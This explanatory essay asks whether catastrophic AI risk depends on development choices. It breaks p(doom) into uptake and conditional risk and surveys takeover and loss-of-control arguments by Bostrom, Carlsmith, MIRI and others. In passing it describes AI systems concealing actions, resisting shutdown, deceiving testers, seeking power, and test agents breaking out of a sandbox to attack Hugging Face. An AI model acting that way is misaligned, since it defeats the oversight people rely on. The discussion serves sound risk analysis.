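# Whether catastrophic risk from advanced AI depends on how AI is developed

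## What it means for the risk to depend on development

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, including planning and research. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace warnings about such machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler and the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and Turing told the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually.

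Today the warnings concern the successors of general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT. Engineers train such a system instead of writing out the rules by which it works. A large network of adjustable numbers learns patterns from enormous collections of text, images and other data, and engineers then train it further on useful tasks. The resulting system can write software, answer examination questions and carry out tasks on a computer, but its developers cannot fully predict what it will do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes wide disagreement among experts about more capable versions. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

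People disagree partly about where the danger comes from. One person may think any machine with enough ability would be dangerous, as any large asteroid on a collision course is. Another may think the danger comes mostly from particular training methods, haste or careless release, much as a bridge's safety depends on how engineers build it.

### The harms in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of whole societies. Existential risk is the subset in which the harm would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. For example, Vold and Harris explain that existing nuclear arsenals could cause unprecedented death tolls, yet experts consider human extinction from nuclear war relatively unlikely, partly because extinction would more likely follow indirectly, through years of scarcity on uninhabitable land. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would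 be an outright existential threat.

Writers on AI often blur the line between "catastrophic" and "existential" risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found people on both sides of the debate using the terms interchangeably, and propose keeping "existential" for extinction. The probability someone reports depends on which meaning they use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of a permanent outcome into two parts. The first is the probability of a specified catastrophe multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to escape extinction or another permanent end state. The second is the probability of a permanent outcome without that catastrophe, such as a gradual and lasting loss of human power, and it drops out only if someone explicitly assumes it is zero. A gradual loss of that kind would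 still harm whole societies, so it counts as catastrophic in the sense above even without a single disaster.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. They had intended it to seek the coin, but in training it had learned to seek the location. The error was harmless in this experiment, but a far more capable system that acquired a goal in the same way might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing it.

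Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, and it requires no fault in the system. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues that an AI system for creating medicinal molecules could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

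Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries have a clear common definition, although California's Senate Bill 53 already includes loss of control among the incidents that leading developers should report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a fairly low bar, requiring only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as a state in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

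An incident in 2026 arguably met the looser definition. OpenAI was using an isolated software environment to test AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by taking actions on a computer. Some of the agents found unexpected ways to communicate with one another, gained access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents were responsible and that it had realized this only afterward. It could still restrict its systems once it knew, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition.

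Misalignment is one of several ways humans could lose control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists deliberate human decisions to release highly independent systems, and gradual change in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### What developers and governments can choose

A development choice is a decision about what AI system to build, how fast to build it, who builds it, or how to train, test and release it.

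Design includes the kind of system a developer builds, such as a narrow tool that only classifies animal species or a general agent with memory, web access and permission to spend money. Design also settles much of a system's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human approval, and affects its controllability, meaning whether people can reliably direct, limit and stop it. Bengio and colleagues point to research on systems that would make predictions without acting as agents.

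During training, developers decide which data a model learns from and which behavior to reward, and they can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. Testing determines how much they find out about the model before anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Pace is how quickly developers move on to more capable systems. Order is what they finish first, for example whether they have working safeguards before they start the next training run. Race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety effort to avoid falling behind, can affect both. It also matters who builds the systems and under what rules. The developer could be a company, a government or several governments together, and it could be bound by law or only by its own promises. In 2025, twelve companies published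 or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and most such measures remain voluntary.

Release is the last of these choices and sometimes the least reversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and modify the model. The developer cannot then recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than if it ran only on the developer's servers.

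Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. On this account, development choices can affect the risk, because training influences propensity and permissions influence opportunity. But someone who believes that high capability brings the harmful propensity with it, and that a capable enough system will make its own opportunities, can accept all three conditions and still conclude that the risk depends only on capability.

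### Three claims that people run together

Three different claims can make it seem pointless to ask how developers ought to build AI:

1. The arrival claim: advanced AI will come whatever anyone decides.
2. The equal-danger claim: advanced AI is just as dangerous however developers build it.
3. The no-uptake claim: nobody can or will take the safer way.

The arrival claim is closely related to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The arrival claim leaves the other two claims open. An investor could be sure that the money at stake guarantees advanced AI within a few decades and still think that a well-tested system with narrow permissions would be much safer than a rushed one. She could also expect governments to require the tests.

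Someone can accept the equal-danger claim and still believe that people can stop AI altogether. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* holds that robustly aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is impossible in principle. On that view, no method of building it helps. The commenter mainly proposes a permanent halt, since "either someone builds it or nobody builds it", but concedes that enforcing one might be complicated or even impossible. A more hopeful person with the same view of alignment could expect the halt to hold, and would then reject both the arrival claim and the no-uptake claim, because people could take the safer path of not building superintelligence.

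A reader of the blog worldspiritsockpuppet comes close to holding the no-uptake claim by itself. This reader expects that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, which contradicts the equal-danger claim, but thinks the world is probably stuck with something like reckless development anyway. The no-uptake claim does not require advanced AI to be certain. A war or a shortage of computer chips might end AI development, and developers might still be careless until then.

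The words "can or will" in the no-uptake claim cover two obstacles. Developers may not know of a safer method, which calls for research, or they may know of one but find it too expensive, which calls for different incentives or rules.

Evidence for the no-uptake claim does not show that advanced AI must arrive. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "don't build one", and reply that it assumes people will recognize that they are about to build a dangerous system and will cooperate to keep everyone from building it. Recognition may fail because new abilities can appear in AI models without warning. Cooperation may fail because people can profit by playing down the danger, and Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. These are serious reasons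 to doubt that people will hold back. But they concern decisions that people make badly, which new laws or evidence could change, whereas the arrival claim holds that advanced AI will arrive whatever people decide.

### Putting the parts into one formula

A short formula from probability theory keeps the claims apart. Let C be a catastrophe from AI, and let m stand for one way of developing it:

P(C) = Σ P(m) × P(C | m), summed over every way m

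For each way m of building AI, P(m) is its uptake, the probability that developers adopt it, and P(C | m) is its conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if they do. The total probability of catastrophe is the sum of P(m) × P(C | m) over all the ways. The ways must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%, and they include never building advanced AI.

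Each claim concerns a different part of the formula. Under the arrival claim, "never build it" has a probability of zero. Under the equal-danger claim, P(C | m) is the same for every way of building it. Under the no-uptake claim, P(m) is near zero for the safer ways of building it.

The following example uses invented figures. In it, advanced AI is certain to arrive, and developers can build it with either current methods or careful ones.

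| Risk with current methods | Risk with careful methods | Uptake of careful methods | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 10% | 36.5% |
| 40% | 5% | 90% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

If the risk is 40% with current methods and 5% with careful ones, then at 10% uptake of careful methods the total risk is 36.5%. Current methods contribute 36 points (90% of 40%) and careful methods contribute 0.5 (10% of 5%). At 90% uptake, they contribute 4 and 4.5 points, for a total of 8.5%. The two risks differ by 35 percentage points, so every ten points of extra uptake lower the total by 3.5 points. If both methods carried a 40% risk, uptake would make no difference.

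If the gap stays at 35 points but uptake is stuck at 10%, because careful methods cost too much and no authority can require them, the total risk stays at 36.5%. The risk still depends heavily on how developers build AI, but nobody can lower it by promoting careful methods. In this example, the only remaining option is to make the current methods less dangerous. The commenter who favors a halt has a different case in mind. If every method carries a 40% risk, but there is a 50% chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI, the total falls to 20%, and the decision that matters is whether to build.

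People in the field call the total "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), authors differ on which outcomes it covers, and there is no standard method for calculating it. Even if both problems were solved, a reader could not tell from the total whether choices about how AI is developed affect the risk. Suppose Ana and Ben each put the risk at 36.5%. Ana's figure comes from the top row of the table, while Ben thinks every method carries a 36.5% risk. If uptake of careful methods rose to 90%, Ana would lower her figure to 8.5% and Ben would keep his, so they disagree about whether safety rules are worth having.

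Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the research institute MIRI, raises the same objection in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He writes that people should want "action-conditional doom", and that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits such totals into four component probabilities. Many different sets of components produce the same total, so the paper warns readers that its component values are illustrations and should not be attributed to the people who gave the totals.

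Some estimates of the total risk already include a guess about what people will decide. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list of estimates that puts its founder, Joep Meindertsma, at 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate for a world in which nobody pauses must therefore be higher than 40%.

The blog worldspiritsockpuppet recommends stating p(doom) for a particular route to advanced AI, such as scaling up large language models. One reader replied that even this example is too vague. Another worries that an attempted pause would give the lead to a less responsible organization, so an estimate of the risk given a pause means little unless we know who pauses and who continues.

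Even a well-specified conditional risk can overstate how much a choice lowers the risk. If developers mostly adopted careful methods when AI was easy to make safe, catastrophe would be rarer among careful developers partly because their problem was easier. Persuading developers with a hard problem to adopt the same methods would then lower the risk by less than the 35 points in the example. To measure the effect of the methods themselves, one has to compare developers who use different methods on equally hard problems.

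## What the main risk arguments assume about development

Most published arguments for AI catastrophe do not state the risk for one particular way of building AI. Some authors give a single estimate of the total risk, which includes a guess about what precautions people will take. Others describe what would happen if nobody took precautions, or if developers used specific methods. To learn whether careful development would help, a reader has to find the premise about how AI is developed.

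### Catastrophe as the default outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Vold and Harris reconstruct the reasoning behind it, drawing on Bostrom and several other writers, in four premises:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. People may be unable to control a system with that advantage.
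3. A system's intelligence does not settle its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals at odds with human values.
4. Whatever their final goals, AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that work against human interests.

It follows only that it is possible for people to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Engineers could also build a bridge that collapses, but that is little evidence about the safety of bridges in general. None of the four premises is about how developers train a system, how long they test it or who they are. Someone could accept all four and still think the risk given careful development is close to zero.

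Bostrom goes further and argues that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence. The first such system might gain enough of an advantage to shape the whole future. Its goals could easily be nothing like human ones, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit, including those people need to live. Good behavior during testing would not show that a system was safe, because one with bad goals might behave well while it was weak.

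Bostrom uses "default" to mean the outcome to expect if developers create superintelligence without effective countermeasures. He discusses countermeasures at length, such as confining the system, installing tripwires that shut it down, and giving it goals that people would endorse. His argument therefore depends on the premise that developers will lack these countermeasures or fail to use them, and he treats this as a matter of choice. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whom Vold and Harris quote, included the same condition in his account of the basic drives of advanced AI, which he described as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

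The distinction between a possible catastrophe and a default one matters for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. The philosopher David Chalmers listed obstacles that might stop this process, one of which is a decision by developers to build the system without a motive to improve itself, or with a stronger motive against doing so. Vold and Harris answer that a defender of the argument must show that such obstacles are unlikely, or at least that there is some chance they will be absent. Some chance is enough to show that an explosion is possible, but to show that it is the default, one must also argue that developers probably will not build in this obstacle.

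### Totals that already include people's response

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, the largest single item in his total of 1 in 6 for all causes. He had already lowered these figures because he expects people to respond to growing dangers with serious efforts. If he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at their current levels, the figures would have been substantially higher.

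Ord illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. He suggests that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers would make the total risk about 1 in 3. This covers all existential risks together, so it does not give a separate business-as-usual figure for AI. It does show that he thinks the risk from AI on the present course is higher than his 1 in 10 estimate.

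The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke his estimate into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that can make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans, and have what he calls advanced capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reproduces his definition of that term, which is that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The estimate covers the period to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The right-hand column shows where a development choice could change the number.

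| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Where development choices enter |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | How fast research proceeds |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Laws and liability that change the incentives |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Safety research and choice of design |
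| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | Testing, and the uses that developers permit |
| The problem grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Monitoring, and how quickly people correct failures |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. He treats the premises as uncertain facts about the future and does not give separate figures for cautious and reckless developers, so the 5% is an average over the ways he thinks developers might act.

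A reader can still use the steps to estimate how much a change would affect the risk. If the first two premises hold, the risk from the remaining four is about 10%. If safety research made aligned systems easier to build, and the third probability fell from 40% to 10% as a result, the total across all six premises would drop from 5% to about 1.3%, provided the other numbers stayed the same.

These estimates are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps can bias the result, so he tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed the bias. Both versions leave out catastrophes that do not center on misaligned AI seeking power, such as those in which AI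 gives the wrong people too much power.

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) later presented his picture of how the problem of alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, "gets solved at a technical level". So he does not regard the difficulty of alignment as fixed, and this is the step in his argument that most directly concerns how developers build AI.

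A more recent estimate is not broken into steps. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He called the risk from existing models low. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, the estimate was his personal view, not an official company figure.

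Hubinger attached no condition to his estimate, so it must already allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within ten years and the chance that someone finds a plan in time. His estimate for a world in which companies build superintelligence this decade without a plan should therefore be higher. He did not say how much higher, and a regulator deciding whether to demand a plan would need that figure.

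His post followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. This belief is a version of the no-uptake claim, but Coxon did not regard it as final. According to Financial Express, he asked AI companies to coordinate and raised the possibility of temporary limits on new capabilities.

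### Forecasts that name the methods

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, claims that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Kraus (2025) quotes this claim in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. The book's title leaves out the condition about techniques and understanding.

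The book makes the following argument. Some group will eventually build superintelligence, because companies are trying to, because AI that automates AI research would speed them up, and because no law of physics prevents it. Engineers train these systems instead of writing their rules, so they cannot tell what a system will do by reading its rules. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks gives it goals in the sense that a chess program has the goal of winning. These goals will not be the ones developers wanted, much as evolution favored people who survived and reproduced but left them with a taste for ice cream. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for humans and would win a conflict with them.

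*The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025, makes much the same case in five points and shows more exactly where development matters. MIRI holds that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely be goal-directed, that it will very likely have the wrong goals, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal, and that a forceful policy response could prevent this catastrophe.

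MIRI's staff think that goal-directed behavior comes almost automatically with the ability to carry out long, complicated tasks, and that developers who want that ability therefore cannot avoid it. But they attribute wrong goals in AI systems to the current state of the field, in which training rewards behavior that developers can observe and offers no way to install a particular goal or check that it is there. They also think AI companies do not take the problem seriously enough, and cite OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, amid resignations.

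MIRI's staff write that there should be ways "in principle" to build AI without these defects, so they don't claim that every way of building it is equally dangerous. But they see such methods as a distant hope that might take several generations of researchers. They doubt that even a well-funded crash program would work, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

They do think it makes no difference whether a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, builds superintelligence with today's knowledge. In September 2025, MIRI (2025) applied this view to a single, tightly controlled international project with all other development banned, and concluded that by far the most likely result would be that everyone dies. Ending the race removes the pressure to hurry, but MIRI argues that the project still wouldn't know how to build superintelligence safely. Such a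 project would lower the risk only if it waited until it knew how.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no "aggressive near-term policy response". That figure is the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone, so MIRI's leaders must put both above 90% without such a response. They do not think superintelligence is inevitable, since they want a worldwide halt, with the ability to track the necessary computer hardware and shut down projects. A halt would reduce the chance that someone builds superintelligence, but the risk if someone did build it would stay the same until research produced better methods.

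Aaron Scher of MIRI repeated the condition in November 2026, when he told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. He also cited an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in which he said the median respondent saw about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone "if we keep building it". That condition is much looser than MIRI's because it could include building carefully, so the 10% and MIRI's 90% are estimates under different conditions.

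Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Development choices affect all three. On alignment, he points out that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, check its progress and add new tests. They might also use AI systems to speed up alignment research. On takeover, he notes that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make it harder for the book's fictional AI to get past the obstacles it faces, and that cheap AI models could monitor a more capable one. On the third question, the story assumes that the world barely reacts after the AI's developers release a system able to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics.

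Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that work on the weaker system may fail on the stronger. Kraus asks why the break between the two should be so clean. Much of the disagreement depends on this, because the book's thesis is conditional on present understanding. If lessons from each generation of AI carry over to the next, developers will understand more by the time they can build superintelligence, and the condition may no longer apply. Otherwise, they will still lack the understanding they need, however many weaker systems they have studied.

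Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, has given forecasts for two courses of development. The interviewer Rob Wiblin summarizes them in the introduction to Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the world will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance it would need to stop later. Wiblin gives no number for the realistic case, so his summary doesn't show how much of the risk Christiano thinks those policies would remove.

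### Races, organizations and release

While Bostrom, Carlsmith and MIRI begin with a system that has the wrong goals, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins with the people and institutions around the system. It divides catastrophic risks into four sources and proposes remedies for each. It does not multiply probabilities to estimate the total risk, and it notes that some of the catastrophes it describes are incompatible with one another.

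For malicious use, the intentional source of risk, the development choice is mostly about release. Suppose several research teams could each publish an AI system with biological skills. If one team thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers, it can publish even if every other team disagrees. The least cautious team therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models, making developers legally liable for damage and improving biosecurity.

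Races are the structural source of risk, because competition can push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over decisions to AI, even though nobody benefits from the result. A single competitor may be unable to choose otherwise, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose collective remedies: safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

Accidents arise within organizations. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI developers to the organizations behind the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. A developer might leak a dangerous model, have it stolen, spend too little on safety research or silence worried employees. A better safety culture, outside audits, several layers of defense and stronger information security would reduce this risk. An organization can adopt most of these measures without waiting for its rivals, although they take time and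 money.

Rogue AI is the source of risk that comes from the technology itself, and it covers most of what Bostrom and MIRI worry about. Hendrycks and colleagues call it more technical than the other sources and recommend research on making AI controllable. But it is connected to the others, since a hurried company with a weak safety culture is less likely to notice that a system is deceiving its testers. Their division of risk into four sources contradicts the equal-danger claim, because two of the sources are bad conditions for development. Hendrycks and colleagues call the risks serious "but not insurmountable".

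The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives no overall probability. It sets out three conditions for loss of control, which could be likely or unlikely depending on how developers train and deploy their systems.

### What would have to go right

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

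In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers stop anyone from building AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. This is the only story in which survival does not depend on a choice about AI development. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this story, partly because AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of roughly human-level systems controlling much of the economy and weaponry might be enough to threaten humanity.

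In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans research into such systems, so the choice is whether to build them at all. The ban would have to last for thousands of years. People would need to agree that the danger is real, resist the profits and trust their rivals to stop too. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might lead to such a ban, as nuclear accidents slowed the building of reactors.

In **alignment**, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference to humanity would be enough. Developers influence the AI's goals through training, though luck might also play a part. The objection to this scenario is also about development, since companies want AI workers that promote their employers' interests, often against the interests of other people. And if one AI system proved harmlessly indifferent and left for space, its developers would go back to work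 on a system they could use.

In the **oversight** scenario, people reliably detect and disable AI systems that would otherwise destroy them. This depends on monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and the people who operate them, all of which can fail. Even small risks add up over a long period. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years is about 63%. Cappelen and colleagues also expect developers to use any safety gains to make their systems more powerful.

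Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection and estimate the total risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The risk is about 81% if each layer has a 5% chance of working, about 66% at 10%, and 0.01% at 90%. They also imagine an "alignment fan", who gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, the ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The failure chances are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to a risk of 21.6%.

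On this person's estimates, the risk would be 90% if a technical plateau were the only protection. The three layers that involve choices lower it to 21.6%. Doubling the chance that oversight works, from 40% to 80%, would lower it further, to 7.2%.

These percentages are illustrations, and the layers affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. So a safety measure can improve oversight while making a ban less likely. Someone who puts most hope in a ban may even prefer making companies pay after an accident to requiring a license beforehand. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one also prevents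 its harm. They suggest preparing to use accidents or near misses to build support for a ban.

### Claims, conditions and remedies

The claims below cover different periods and outcomes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as a failure to survive, while Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within ten years.

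| Author | Claim | Condition | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of superintelligence | Developers lack effective countermeasures | Solving the control problem before building it |
| Ord | 1 in 10 within a century | None, and the figure already allows for a serious human response | A stronger response than he expects |
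| Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | About 5% by 2070, later above 10% | None for the total, but each step assumes the earlier ones | Making any of the first five premises less likely, for example by making aligned systems easier to build |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Four sources of catastrophic risk, with no total | Differs by source: misuse, competition, weak organizations, uncontrolled AI | Restricted access, regulation, international coordination, audits, safety research |
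| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | Anything like current techniques and understanding | An international treaty to stop research that could lead to it |
| MIRI | Extinction more than 90% likely | No aggressive policy response in the near term | A worldwide halt until alignment is possible |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control is possible, and experts disagree about how likely | Capability, propensity and opportunity together | Training that limits harmful propensities, deployment that limits opportunity |
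| Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | None stated | A plan for aligning superintelligence, which he says Anthropic lacks |
| Scher | Superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong | Current methods and understanding | Learning how to build it safely before building it |
| Christiano | About a coin flip for an AI takeover | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Slowing down, shared safety standards, international coordination |
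| Cappelen and colleagues | From 0.01% to about 81% in their illustrations | All four layers of protection fail | A ban, alignment or oversight, depending on which is most likely to work |

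## The charge that risk arguments treat technology as autonomous

Bostrom, Carlsmith, MIRI and the others disagree about which conditions make AI dangerous. Some critics think they share a deeper mistake, which is to describe AI as a force that advances by itself, so that people can only prepare for its arrival. If the critics are right, the conditions matter less than they seem to, because in the arguments nobody chooses among them.

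### The belief that nobody steers technology

The charge comes from an older debate about technology. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a sweeping version of the determinist view in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used the word "technique" for every method that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in offices, schools and armies as well as factories. Ellul thought that once people can compare methods by their efficiency, they stop making real choices. A factory owner who sees that one process costs half as much as another will use the cheaper one, and if she refuses, a competitor will use it and put her out of business. New methods also create problems that call for more methods. Cars, for example, cause traffic jams, which create a need for traffic engineers. Ellul concluded that technique grows without anybody planning it, and that people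 adjust their morals and politics to fit.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the ways writers have described technology as out of human control. He took the worry seriously without supposing that machines have a will of their own. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company that owns large power stations may start persuading its customers to use more electricity. Winner also argued that the disaster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* happens because Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature and gives no thought to how it will live among people. So someone can believe that a technology is out of control and still hold its makers responsible.

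Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, separates a critical form of determinism from an optimistic one, in which the development of technology improves society or at least makes improvement easier. Both forms discourage democratic control, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to ask for a vote on it. Dotson (2015), who studies technology and politics, calls determinism's antidemocratic slant well recognized and credits Winner with the first analysis of its political implications.

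In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to salvage what was useful in technological determinism. He observed that people mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, and he proposed treating it as a family of claims that differ in strength. Some concern how far technology develops independently of anyone's intentions, and others how strongly it shapes society. Dafoe thought determinists and their opponents could both be right, depending above all on the scale at which they look. Someone studying a single design sees engineers, managers and customers arguing over it, while someone studying a whole continent over two centuries sees nearly every country building railways.

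Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Countries and companies compete, and those that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to defeat, absorb or outsell those that don't. Others copy the winners. Japan is a familiar example. The United States used warships to force it to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a few decades a new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and built up modern industry. Many Japanese people disliked these changes, but the country's leaders thought that refusing them would mean foreign domination. On this account, rivalry between people drives technological change, rather than any inner logic of technology, so the outcome is fixed only to the extent that the rivalry is.

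Determinism about how technology develops supports the arrival claim. Determinism about its effects on society comes close to the equal-danger claim, because the effects would then follow from the technology however developers built it. Dafoe's mechanism also supports the no-uptake claim, since a developer who spends resources on careful methods may lose to one who doesn't.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

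Critics often count Bostrom among the determinists, and he did publish a general claim about where technology is heading. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, that if scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible ...". By "possible" he meant consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

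The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular inventions. People could have gained the ability to cross an ocean by air, for example, with either airships or airplanes. Bostrom believes the conjecture because he thinks neglecting a line of research only delays it. Work elsewhere improves instruments and understanding until even a tiny effort is enough to develop the neglected technology. Chips designed for video games, for example, later made it much cheaper to train large neural networks. Bostrom compares long-range forecasting to predicting a journey. Nobody may know where a traveler will be one hour after setting out, but it may be easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

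The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a stronger version of the conjecture that covers "all possible technological capabilities" that the laws of physics allow. Without the words "important basic", the conjecture would include even useless technologies.

Bostrom names two ways his own version could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology they could develop, even though it is the only route to some capability and research in general continues. He adds that a reader might find the basic idea plausible and then look for exceptions.

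If AI that surpasses people is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that a ban on AI research alone would eventually fail if the rest of science continued. Anyone who accepts the conjecture should therefore doubt the "cultural plateau" of Cappelen and colleagues, in which a ban lasts for thousands of years. But the conjecture is weaker than the arrival claim. It sets no date, so AI could arrive in ten years or a thousand, and it does not apply to a world that gives up technological development altogether. A ban on AI that held forever while other research continued would refute the conjecture.

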